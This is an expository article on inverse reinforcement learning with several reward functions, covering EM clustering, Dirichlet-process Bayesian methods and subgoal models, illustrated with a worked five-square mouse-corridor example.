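# Recovering several reward functions from one unlabelled set of demonstrations, and why shared skills break the standard models

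## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, and what changes when there are several

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from demonstrations of its behaviour. Each demonstration is a sequence of the situations the agent met and the actions it took. The output is a reward function, which represents the agent's goal by scoring situations or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the computer searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem in 1964, and economists took it up in the 1970s to estimate preferences. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced some of the first methods for it in machine learning.

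People now use IRL to study animals, train robots and predict what drivers will do. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and uses data from 110 million trips. With a reward function, a computer can work out new behaviour when circumstances change. Copying actions directly would be simpler, but the copied actions are only good for the circumstances in which they were recorded.

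Most IRL methods assume that the agent had one goal throughout, but many recordings show several. A mouse in a maze looks for water and later heads home, and a driver keeps to a lane, overtakes, then parks. Recovering several reward functions from such recordings is harder than recovering one when nobody has marked which goal the agent was pursuing at each point. Much of the debate is about skills, which are stretches of behaviour that pursue one reward function and can recur elsewhere, and whether the standard models are flexible enough to let the same skill serve different ends.

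### A world of five squares

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and environment dynamics T(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

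A simple example is a mouse in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with water on square 1 and a nest on square 5. The mouse can step left or right. Its steps always succeed, except that a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. When the mouse is thirsty, stepping onto square 1 earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and nothing counts after the mouse reaches the water.

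A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions we need the action value Q(s,a), the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,b)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions b. From square 3, a step left brings the thirsty mouse to the water on its second step, so Q is 0.9. A step right costs it two extra steps, and Q falls to 0.9³, or 0.729.

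A flawless mouse would therefore always go left, and a single slip to the right would rule out the water reward altogether. To avoid that, most methods let the agent err, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula is the softmax, or Boltzmann, likelihood:

P(a|s) = exp(τQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(τQ(s,b))

The number τ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At τ = 0, the mouse goes left or right with equal probability. On square 3, it goes left 85% of the time at τ = 10 and 97% of the time at τ = 20. These are the thirsty mouse's values on the three middle squares. The values for a mouse that wants its nest are the same, but with left and right swapped and squares 2 and 4 swapped.

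| Square | Q(left) | Q(right) | P(left) at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.82 |

Economists derive a formula of the same form by assuming, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the agent always takes its best action but responds to passing influences the observer can't see. If those influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the agent's choices look like softmax choices to the observer.

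### From behaviour back to reward

In IRL, we know S, A, T and γ, have the demonstrations, and want to find R. For any candidate R, we can compute Q, turn it into action probabilities, and multiply the probabilities of the recorded actions to get the probability of the demonstrations under that R. Most later work builds on two methods from the 2000s.

Maximum entropy IRL describes each step by features, such as "arrived at the water", and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most random behaviour that collects the same feature totals as the demonstrations on average, because anything less random would imply a preference that isn't in the data. A 2010 refinement, which handles chance in the environment properly, gives a softmax policy with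 a "soft" Q. This Q replaces the usual maximum over next actions with a smoothed maximum that allows for the agent's randomness later on. To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, solves for the policy, computes the feature totals it would produce, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of. When the totals match, the weights are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable.

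Bayesian IRL keeps a distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior, for example one in which most states carry almost no reward, and multiply it by the softmax likelihood with the ordinary Q. The posterior has no closed form, so a sampler moves through the space of reward functions, spending more time where the posterior is high, and the average of the samples is the estimate. Their model also assumes that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change with time or with what the agent has already seen and done, so it doesn't fit a mouse that drinks and then heads home.

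Inferring a distribution over rewards is useful because behaviour rarely singles out one reward. In a four-state example, Ramachandran and Amir show a policy that makes sense whether the high reward is at any one of three states. In the standard extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every action is optimal and the reward fits any behaviour, as Ranchod (2017) points out in *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators*. The softmax removes this problem. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that constant rewards cannot account for all behaviour under the maximum entropy model. In the corridor, a zero reward predicts that the mouse is equally likely to go left or right, which soon conflicts with the observations if the mouse mostly walks left.

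It doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. Imagine a mouse with no interest in water that merely dislikes stepping right, by 0.190 on square 2, 0.171 on square 3 and 0.154 on square 4. The gap between its two Q values on each square is exactly the thirsty mouse's gap, so the two mice behave identically at every τ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the general result for the soft version of the problem. Suppose we know the policy π perfectly. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

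R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces that policy, where λ plays the part of 1/τ. So one number per state stays free. The corridor has ten reward values (five squares, two actions each), and the policy supplies only five independent probabilities.

The choice among these rewards matters when the environment changes. If the corridor is joined into a ring, so that a step right from square 5 lands on the water, the thirsty mouse on square 4 now turns right, while the one that dislikes stepping right still goes left. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines that reward up to a constant.

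### One reward fitted to two goals

All of that ambiguity arises with a single goal. Now let the recordings come from two mice, one always thirsty and the other always bound for the nest. Each makes three journeys, starting once from each middle square, and neither takes a wrong step. Pooled together, the six demonstrations contain these twelve steps:

| Square | Steps left | Steps right |
|---|---|---|
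| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

An observer who assumes there is one reward looks for a policy that goes left three quarters of the time on square 2, half the time on square 3 and a quarter of the time on square 4. A reward of 1 for arriving at *either* end, with τ at about 5.8, produces exactly those proportions. The fitted agent values water and nest equally and tends towards whichever is nearer, but even one step from its goal it turns the wrong way one time in four. Neither mouse behaves like this. From square 4, the thirsty mouse goes left every time, while the fitted agent does so only one time in four. A one-goal model can only treat conflicting goals as noise, so it represents two perfectly reliable mice as a single careless one.

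This problem is hard to detect because the fit looks excellent. No single policy could match the counts better, and comparing predicted with observed actions in each square would show nothing wrong. The same is true beyond the corridor. Rawat and Rust observe that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the policy perfectly, whatever the true reward was. Pooled action frequencies alone therefore can't refute a one-reward model if the reward is free to vary with state and action.

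The problem appears when we look at whole journeys. The thirsty mouse starts on square 4 and steps left three times. The single fitted policy gives this journey a probability of ¼ × ½ × ¾, or about 9%, while a model with two goals, each in force for half of the demonstrations, gives it 50%. Over all six journeys, the recordings are about 22 times as probable under the two-goal model as under the single policy. The evidence for a second goal comes from how the steps within a demonstration are correlated, so there would be none if every recording were a single step long. This suggests that there are limits on how many rewards can be recovered from data.

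Ranchod simulated a three-lane highway to measure how much reward a learner can lose by fitting one reward function to demonstrations of several goals. The demonstrator either hit as many cars as possible, kept to the right-hand lane without collisions, or kept to the left-hand lane without collisions. It had a 2% chance of switching goals at each step. There were 16 demonstrations of 500 steps. Scored by the goal in force at each step, the demonstrator earned 39,093 per demonstration, while behaviour derived from one reward fitted to all the demonstrations earned −14,453. In a second simulation, with a quadcopter that flew through hoops or avoided them, the figures were 82,616 and 139. Ranchod designed the goals to clash, with a 500-point penalty for a collision or a hoop at the wrong moment, so we can infer little about milder conflicts from the size of the gap. But the single reward did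 worse in both simulations, as one would expect from the corridor.

### Two kinds of mixing

Goals can mix across demonstrations, as with the two mice, where each demonstration has a single reward but the rewards differ. They can also mix within one demonstration, as when a single mouse drinks and then goes home. The models for these two cases differ enough that it is useful to check which case a method handles.

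*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) addresses the case where each demonstration follows a single reward function, but the demonstrations have "different but unlabelled intents". "Unlabelled" means that the data doesn't show which demonstrations share a reward function. The number of reward functions may also be unknown, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) infers it along with the functions themselves. Keeping track of the possible assignments is still fairly simple. With six journeys and two goals, there are 2⁶, or 64, ways to assign a goal to each journey, and every step of a journey provides evidence about the same choice.

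When the reward can change within a demonstration, each step needs its own assignment to a reward function, and the twelve steps allow 4,096 combinations. It is also unknown when the reward switches, or whether it switches at all in a given demonstration. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) handles this with a hidden index at each step that selects one of K reward functions. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a five-by-five grid as a test world, where the agent heads for one corner until repeated barriers make it give up and go back towards the opposite one. Grouping whole demonstrations could not separate those two goals, since both can occur in the same demonstration.

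Ranchod argues that switching is also the more natural case. Someone who wants to teach the skills of baking will bake a cake, not pour milk over and over and then crack eggs over and over. But the learner then has to find where one skill ends and the next begins, and it could easily mistake "crack an egg, then stir" for a single skill. If the model allows too few skills, it merges different goals, as in the corridor. If nothing restrains the number of skills, the model can fit the demonstrations perfectly by inventing a new skill for every time step, each with a trivial reward that favours the action taken, but this degenerate solution is uninformative.

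In both kinds of mixing, inferring the rewards and inferring the assignments depend on each other. If we knew the assignments, we could run ordinary IRL on each group of steps, and if we knew the rewards, we could compute Q values for each and find which reward best explains each step. Since we know neither, many methods guess one, use it to improve the other, and repeat.

### Hidden skills and the skill transition matrix

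For switching within a demonstration we need some account of how one skill follows another. The common choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which an unseen variable moves from value to value with fixed probabilities and generates what we observe. Here the unseen variable is the current skill, written z, and we observe the squares and the steps. The next skill depends on the current skill and on nothing earlier. The probabilities form the skill transition matrix M, with a row for each current skill and a column for each next one. A mouse in the corridor might have this one:

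| Current skill | Next: seek water | Next: go to nest |
|---|---|---|
| Seek water | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Go to nest | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to 1. The large numbers on the diagonal make skills persist, so this mouse seeks water for four steps at a stretch on average and heads for the nest for five. If every number on the diagonal were 1, the mouse would never switch skills, and each demonstration would have only one reward.

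The matrix lets evidence accumulate from step to step. Suppose we are sure that the mouse was heading for its nest a moment ago, and it now steps left from square 3. The matrix gives a 20% chance that it has just switched to seeking water. With τ at 10, a left step has probability 0.85 under the water reward and 0.15 under the nest reward, so Bayes' rule raises the 20% to 58%. A second step left, from square 2, raises it to 84%, because two slips in a row are less likely than one. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* uses the Baum–Welch algorithm, which extends this reasoning to the whole recording, using later steps as well as earlier ones. For every step, it computes the probability of each skill and of each pair of successive skills.

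In a textbook HMM each observation depends only on the hidden variable. That won't do here, because what the mouse does also depends on where its last step left it, so Ranchod adds a link from each observation to the next. For a recording of n steps the full model multiplies together the probabilities of the first skill and the first state with

Π P(aₜ|sₜ,zₜ) × Π T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × Π M(zₜ,zₜ₊₁)

where the first product runs over all n steps and the other two over the n − 1 moves between them.

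Two different things in this formula are called "transition probabilities", and what follows depends on keeping them separate. The environment dynamics T describe the corridor. They give the next square, given the current square and the step, and are the same whether the mouse wants water or sleep. The skill transition matrix M describes the mouse and gives its next skill. Polishing the floor so that one step in ten slips changes only T, whereas feeding the mouse salt changes only M.

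T and M also play different parts in the inference. For a fixed set of rewards, T contributes the same factor however we assign skills to steps, so it cancels when we compare assignments, although it still affects Q, which depends on where actions lead. M doesn't cancel, because it makes some sequences of skills more probable than others before we look at the actions. The simplest way to use M is to share one matrix across all demonstrations, but this assumes that mice recorded at different times of day or year have the same switching habits.

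## One reward function per demonstration: clustering whole demonstrations

When no demonstration switches skills, the only hidden variable is which reward function each one follows, so the task is to group the demonstrations and infer one reward function per group. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents an algorithm for this. One of its examples is a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait in a visible spot to pick up a passenger. Recordings of such behaviour are much easier to get than recordings labelled with each person's purpose.

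### Expectation-maximisation on three journeys

Their algorithm is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some data is missing, in this case the group labels. The user picks the number of clusters K. Each cluster j has a reward function with feature weights θⱼ, which leads to a softmax policy πⱼ, and a share ρⱼ, the fraction of demonstrations that belong to it. The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between two steps.

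The expectation step holds the rewards fixed and computes the probability zᵢⱼ that demonstration i belongs to cluster j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a|s) / Σ ρₗ Π πₗ(a|s)

where the products run over the steps of demonstration i and the sum runs over all clusters l. This is just Bayes' rule, and the environment dynamics again cancel.

The maximisation step holds the z values fixed and refits everything else:

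ρⱼ = (1/N) Σ zᵢⱼ

θⱼ = the weights that maximise Σ zᵢⱼ log P(demonstration i | θⱼ)

where N is the number of demonstrations and both sums run over them. The second line is ordinary IRL, except that a demonstration with z = 0.3 counts as three tenths of a demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues climb the gradient of this weighted log probability. To make sure the gradient exists everywhere, they replace the maximum over next actions in Q with an average that leans towards the better actions.

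We can do one iteration by hand in the corridor, using the ordinary maximum to keep the numbers simple. Suppose there are two clusters, one with a reward only for reaching the water and the other with a reward only for reaching the nest. We don't know how large the rewards are, so we start each at 0.5. We also start with equal shares and τ = 10. A mouse in the water cluster then steps left with probability 0.721 on square 2, 0.702 on square 3 and 0.683 on square 4. The nest cluster's probabilities are the mirror image.

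In the first demonstration, the mouse goes straight from square 4 to the water. In the second, it goes straight from square 2 to the nest. In the third, it starts at square 3 and steps right, then left twice, before the recording stops.

| Demonstration | P(steps), water reward | P(steps), nest reward | Chance it is in the water cluster | Same, after one refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: left, left, left | 0.346 | 0.026 | 93% | 99% |
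| 2: right, right, right | 0.026 | 0.346 | 7% | 2% |
| 3: right, left, left | 0.143 | 0.058 | 71% | 83% |

The fourth column gives the results of the expectation step. For the wavering mouse, this is 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.058), or 0.71. In the maximisation step, the water cluster's share becomes (0.93 + 0.07 + 0.71)/3, or 0.57. We then choose the rewards that make the weighted steps most probable, which are 0.89 for water and 0.76 for the nest. The nest reward rises less because the wavering mouse's two steps to the left count against it with a weight of 0.29. Recomputing the memberships with these values gives the last column. All three are now closer to 0 or 1, and the demonstrations together are about 1.6 times as probable as at the start.

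If we had started both clusters with the same reward, they would never have separated. Every demonstration would have been 50% in each cluster, so both refits would have used the same weighted data and produced identical rewards at every iteration. This is an extreme case of a common weakness in EM, which only improves on its current estimate and so can settle on a poor local optimum.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One expert walked to the goal around the puddles and the other ignored them. The first expert gave five demonstrations and the second gave seven. With K set to 5, EM found two distinct policies and three copies. It put the clear demonstrations into the right clusters and divided the ambiguous ones between them. After the first iteration, for example, one path had a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert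 who avoided puddles.

For a harder test, a person drove a simulated three-lane highway in four styles, which combined hitting or avoiding other cars with tolerating or avoiding the verge. EM clustered the recordings, which lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, with K set to 6. The learner was then given a new drive by someone who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. It uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the new drive belongs to each cluster, then plans for the average of the cluster rewards, weighted by these probabilities. If a mouse seems 85% likely to be thirsty, for instance, the learner plans for a reward of 0.85 at the water and 0.15 at the nest. This gives the best policy on average, because the total reward a policy earns is linear in the reward function. On the highway, this method did much better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling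 all the drives as if one driver had produced them.

### Tables for an unknown number of goals

K is hard to choose when the number of goals is part of what we want to find out. The surplus clusters in the puddle world were harmless copies, but a surplus cluster can also fit the quirks of one or two demonstrations, and likelihood alone never penalizes adding one.

A Dirichlet process avoids the choice by putting a prior on every possible way of dividing the demonstrations, into any number of clusters. People usually explain it through the Chinese restaurant process. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, credit the metaphor to Pitman and Dubins, who had in mind the seemingly infinite seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. The restaurant has endless tables. The first customer sits at the first one, and the nth customer chooses

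an occupied table k with probability mₖ / (n − 1 + α)

a new table with probability α / (n − 1 + α)

where mₖ is the number of people already at table k and α, the concentration parameter, is a positive number that sets how readily people start new tables. For our purposes the customers are demonstrations and the tables are clusters.

Take the six journeys of the thirsty mouse and the nest-bound mouse, with α = 1, and suppose they arrive in the order thirsty, thirsty, nest, thirsty, nest, nest. If each mouse keeps to its own table, the seating goes like this:

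| Journey | P(table 1) | P(table 2) | P(new table) | Seat taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1 | new (table 1) |
| 2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | table 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | new (table 2) |
| 4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | table 1 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | table 2 |
| 6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | table 2 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the seats taken gives 1/180. The order of arrival doesn't affect this number. Gershman and Blei show that the probability of a seating is always

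α^K Π (mₖ − 1)! / Π (i − 1 + α)

where K is the number of occupied tables, the first product runs over the tables and the second over the customers i. Only the table sizes appear in it. This property, exchangeability, is needed for the method to make sense, because the order of files in a folder shouldn't affect what we infer from them.

Putting all six journeys at one table has probability 1/6, so before looking at the behaviour, the prior prefers one goal to the correct grouping by 30 to 1. But the data can overcome this. The best single policy gave the twelve steps a probability of about 0.0007. Two rewards that each predict their own mouse perfectly would give them a probability of 1, which is about 1,400 times as much. That leaves the correct grouping ahead by about 48 to 1. (A full calculation would also average over the possible rewards at each table, which usually adds a further charge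 for the second reward.)

The expected number of tables grows slowly, roughly as α log n. When α = 1, it is 2.45 for six demonstrations and about 7.5 for a thousand.

The restaurant's rule also follows from the ordinary mixture with a fixed number of clusters, as that number grows. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, starts with K clusters and a symmetric Dirichlet prior on their shares, with parameter α/K. The chance of joining cluster k is then (mₖ + α/K) / (n − 1 + α). As K grows, the chance of joining any particular empty cluster approaches zero, but the number of empty clusters grows too, so their combined chance approaches α / (n − 1 + α), which is the restaurant's rule for a new table.

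### A reward function at every table

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined this prior with Bayesian IRL by assigning a reward function to each table. Whenever a demonstration opens a new table, the model draws that table's reward from a base distribution, such as a normal distribution on each feature weight. All demonstrations at the table follow that reward, with the usual softmax errors. Formally, a draw from the Dirichlet process is a distribution over a countable list of rewards. Each demonstration draws its reward from this distribution, and demonstrations that draw the same reward form a cluster.

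The posterior now covers both the seating and the rewards. Choi and Kim sample from it with Metropolis-Hastings, which proposes a random change to the current guess and accepts it with a probability that depends on the posterior. Their sampler alternates between two kinds of change.

The first reseats demonstrations. The sampler takes each demonstration in turn, treats it as the last to arrive, and draws a candidate table by the restaurant rule. If the candidate is a new table, it also draws a reward from the base distribution. It accepts the move with probability

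min{1, P(demonstration | candidate reward) / P(demonstration | current reward)}

The table sizes don't appear in this ratio because the sampler has already used them to propose a table, and Neal shows that they cancel when the proposal comes from the prior. Suppose the wavering mouse is at the nest table, with both rewards still at 0.5. The sampler always accepts a proposed move to the water table, because 0.143 is larger than 0.058, and it accepts the reverse move 41% of the time. EM represents the same uncertainty with fractional memberships, whereas this sampler seats the mouse at one table in each sample, so the uncertainty shows up as variation between samples.

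The sampler is weakest at creating new clusters. It draws each new cluster's reward function without using the demonstration, so most draws will explain the demonstration badly. With 12 demonstrations and α = 1, it also proposes a new cluster only one time in twelve. Neal finds that this type of sampler seems adequate in practice, but wonders whether one that considered new clusters more often would be more efficient. He also notes that methods that change one assignment at a time can get stuck in groupings that are hard to leave by small changes.

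The second kind of change adjusts the reward r at each occupied table. A purely random adjustment would usually make things worse when there are many features, so Choi and Kim let the gradient steer it:

r* = r + (δ²/2) ∇ log f(r) + δε

Here f(r) is the prior probability of r times the probability of all the demonstrations at that table, δ is a step size, and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term pushes the reward towards values that explain the demonstrations better, while the noise stops it from settling on a single best value. The push has a side effect, which is that proposals uphill are easier to make than proposals back down. The acceptance probability corrects for it:

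min{1, f(r*) g(r*,r) / (f(r) g(r,r*))}

where g(r,r*) is the probability density of proposing r* from r. Without the g terms, the sampler would spend too much time near the peaks and understate how uncertain the rewards are.

This also takes less computation than EM, because Babeş-Vroman and colleagues run a whole IRL procedure for every cluster in every iteration, while Choi and Kim take one gradient step. In Choi and Kim's timing test, on a small grid with ten demonstrations per reward, the sampler converged in much less time than EM.

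### What the sampler gained

Choi and Kim compared their method with the EM algorithm and with Bayesian IRL run separately on each demonstration. Their main measure is the expected value difference, which is how much value an agent loses under the true reward by following the best policy for the inferred reward, so zero is a perfect score.

The first experiment used an eight-by-eight grid, where moves failed 20% of the time and the reward depended on which of sixteen blocks the agent was in. The demonstrations were 40 steps long and came from agents following three different rewards. With only a few demonstrations per reward, all the methods did about equally badly, because there was too little data to group the demonstrations correctly. As the data grew, the grouping methods did better than separate inference, and the sampler did better than EM whether EM was limited to three, six or nine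 clusters.

On a simulated highway, three drivers provided three demonstrations each. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one keeping to the left-hand lane and one to the right. The third drove more slowly and ran into other cars. These are averages over ten data sets, with standard errors for the value lost:

| Method | Value lost | Clusters found | Value lost on new drives |
|---|---|---|---|
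| Separate inference for each demonstration | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.20 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.10 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| Choi and Kim, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.30 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| Choi and Kim, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct number of clusters. It found only 2.2 on average, so it must often have merged two drivers, and a merged reward fits poorly when one driver avoids the cars that another hits. Giving EM three extra clusters mostly fixed this. Much of the sampler's lead over EM therefore seems to come from avoiding bad local solutions, and less from not having to be told K. The sampler's improvement over separate inference, which doesn't need K either, is much smaller, from 0.52 to about 0.35.

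The last domain was a version of the game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations from each of four players. An expert collected coins and killed enemies, one player only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and the fourth did neither and hurried to the end. The game has too many states to solve exactly, and Choi and Kim had only a simulator, so they used an IRL method that works from simulated play. Their sampler put one of the coin collector's games in the expert's cluster and otherwise kept the players apart. It used five clusters for the four players because it split the enemy killer's three games between two clusters. EM mixed up several players even after 100 restarts. The test was small, with twelve recordings of deliberately distinct styles. The fifth cluster is an early sign that the inferred number of clusters may not equal the number of goals.

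The Dirichlet process also helps when a new demonstration arrives. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that it follows one of the rewards already found. Choi and Kim allow for its reward being new, with prior probability α / (α + M), where M is the number of demonstrations so far. With α at 1, that would be 10% after nine highway drives.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) combined the two approaches in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*. They kept EM's fractional memberships but used the restaurant process to open new clusters, and ran maximum entropy IRL within each cluster. To save time, they took a single gradient step on each reward per iteration and resampled the memberships, which removes clusters that hold very little probability.

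### Better starting points and richer rewards

EM can settle on a local solution that has the wrong rewards but predicts new demonstrations almost as well as a better solution would. Snoswell and colleagues showed this in 2021 on random grid worlds, each with three types of traveller who preferred to cross different terrain. To get a better starting point, they group the demonstrations before doing any IRL. They add up the features along each demonstration, run a standard clustering algorithm on the totals, fit a reward to each group, and start EM from the result. Over 100 worlds, EM needed 3.4 iterations from this start and 17.2 from a random one. The error in the recovered set of rewards fell from 6.75 to 3.70, close to the 3.65 they got when they supplied the correct labels. But the average negative log-likelihood on new demonstrations only fell from 20.05 to 19.65, so a user who ran EM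 from a random start and checked only its predictions would have had little warning that the rewards were wrong.

The remedy relies on demonstrations with different goals having different feature totals. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the starting point is close to a solution of EM when the groups are far enough apart. In GPS records of taxi drivers in Porto, the groups overlapped a lot, and a crude version of the starting point, which uses each group's average features directly as its reward weights, saved no time. Fitting a proper reward to each group still saved time, cutting the average number of iterations from 3.3 to 1.2.

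Early methods also required rewards to be weighted sums of known features. If an agent wants squares that are both red and striped, no weighted sum of "red" and "striped" can express this exactly, because a square with only one of these features would also get some of the reward. Vroman's 2014 dissertation, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the single-reward method to such cases with decision trees and neural networks.

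Bighashdel and colleagues combined neural networks with the restaurant process in 2021. In their model, all clusters share one network that turns the raw features of a state into more useful ones, and each cluster's reward is its own weighted sum of those features. One of their test worlds rewards a square when exactly four cells in its neighbourhood have a certain colour and penalises it when there are five. A weighted sum over the cells can favour more or less of the colour, but not exactly four cells. Their method beat both EM and Choi and Kim's sampler in that world, and also in new worlds they generated after learning the rewards. The number of clusters still depended on α. With three true goals, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values gave fewer clusters, higher values gave more, and both made the imitation worse.

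People still use and develop these methods, for example in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) mentions an application of EM that sorted students into types using 17 discrete features of their learning behaviour. It also objects that most multi-intention methods can't handle large continuous state spaces.

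### Two tasks with a skill in common

Neural networks and better starting points leave the basic assumption as it was. Choi and Kim state it outright: the reward function does not change within a demonstration. We can see it in the probability that all these models give to a demonstration:

Σ ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a|s)

The sum over clusters is outside the product over steps, so a single j applies to the whole demonstration. This is still true with EM's fractional memberships, which are probabilities for which one reward applied throughout. A 70% membership in the water cluster means a 70% probability that the mouse wanted water for the whole demonstration, not that it wanted water 70% of the time.

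Suppose a mouse starts on square 4 and takes two steps towards the water, then changes its mind on square 2 and walks three steps to its nest. With both rewards back at 1 and equal shares, EM puts this recording in the nest cluster with a probability of 83%. It treats the first two steps as errors, and the next refit counts them, with a weight of 0.83, as evidence that nest-bound mice sometimes walk the wrong way. A model that could switch from the water reward to the nest reward after two steps would make the actions 35 times as probable as the nest reward alone does, before any penalty for switching. Giving the recording its own cluster wouldn't help much, because the mouse goes left from square 3 and later goes right from it, and a single fixed policy has to treat one of those steps as an error.

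Adding a record of the agent's past actions to the state can avoid that conflict, but the clusters still can't share data about the skills they have in common. Suppose a cook has four skills, and each dish uses two of them, in either order. If each of the twelve possible dishes has its own cluster, each reward is learned from a twelfth of the demonstrations on average, even though each skill appears in half of the dishes. If cakes and omelettes both involve cracking eggs, a hundred cake demonstrations don't help the model learn about cracking eggs for omelettes.

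Something similar happened on a small scale in the *Mario* experiment. The expert's cluster and the coin collector's cluster both had a weight of 1.00 on coins, and their policies collected 21.60 and 21.55 coins on average. The sampler had to infer the preference for coins twice, from four games in one cluster and two in the other. The shared network of Bighashdel and colleagues lets clusters share a description of the world, but not a piece of behaviour. Two demonstrations that share one skill but differ in the rest of their reward must still go in separate clusters.

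## Several subgoals within one demonstration

If we cluster pieces smaller than a whole demonstration, one demonstration can draw on several rewards and share some of them with other demonstrations. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) used the smallest piece, a single action and the state in which the agent took it. They kept the restaurant process, but each customer is now one of these steps. The egg-cracking steps in a cake demonstration and an omelette demonstration can then be assigned to the same reward.

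One step carries very little evidence about a reward function, so the rewards have to be simple. Each table has a subgoal, which is a single state g, and its reward function is

R(s) = c if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where c is a positive constant. This leaves only as many possible reward functions as there are states. A complicated demonstration becomes a collection of steps towards different subgoals. In a second version of the model, the subgoal is a combination of feature values, such as "red and striped", and every state with that combination earns the reward.

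The model generates each step i as follows. The agent is in state sᵢ and picks a table zᵢ by the restaurant rule. If the table is new, it gets a subgoal from a prior P(g). The agent then picks an action by the softmax rule, using the Q values for that table's subgoal. The joint probability is

Π P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g of table zᵢ) × P(z₁,…,z_N) × Π P(gⱼ)

where the first product runs over the N steps, the middle term is the restaurant's probability for the whole seating, and the last product runs over the occupied tables.

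### Redrawing one assignment

Suppose the mouse starts in its nest on square 5, walks to the water on square 1 and walks back. That makes eight steps, four to the left and four to the right. We don't know which table each step belongs to, or what the subgoals are. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given the current values of all the others. For the assignment of step i, the probabilities are proportional to

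mⱼ P(aᵢ|sᵢ,gⱼ) for an occupied table j

α P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g′) for a new table, with its subgoal g′ drawn from the prior

where mⱼ is the number of other steps at table j. As before, the sampler treats the step it is reseating as the last to arrive.

Suppose the sampler has put the four outward steps at a water table and the homeward steps at a nest table, and is redrawing the table for the step right from square 2. Let τ be 10, α be 1, and the subgoal drawn for a possible new table be square 3.

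| Table | Weight from the restaurant rule | P(right from square 2) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 0.130 | 0.52 | 13% |
| Nest | 3 | 0.823 | 2.47 | 64% |
| New, subgoal on square 3 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.87 | 23% |

The table for water is the largest, but it predicts the step badly. The new table predicts the step best, but the restaurant rule gives it the lowest weight.

The sampler also redraws the subgoal of each occupied table, with probabilities proportional to

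P(gⱼ) Π P(aᵢ|sᵢ,gⱼ)

where the product runs over the steps at that table. (Michini and How print a sum here, but their joint probability implies a product, which is also the form in Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*.)

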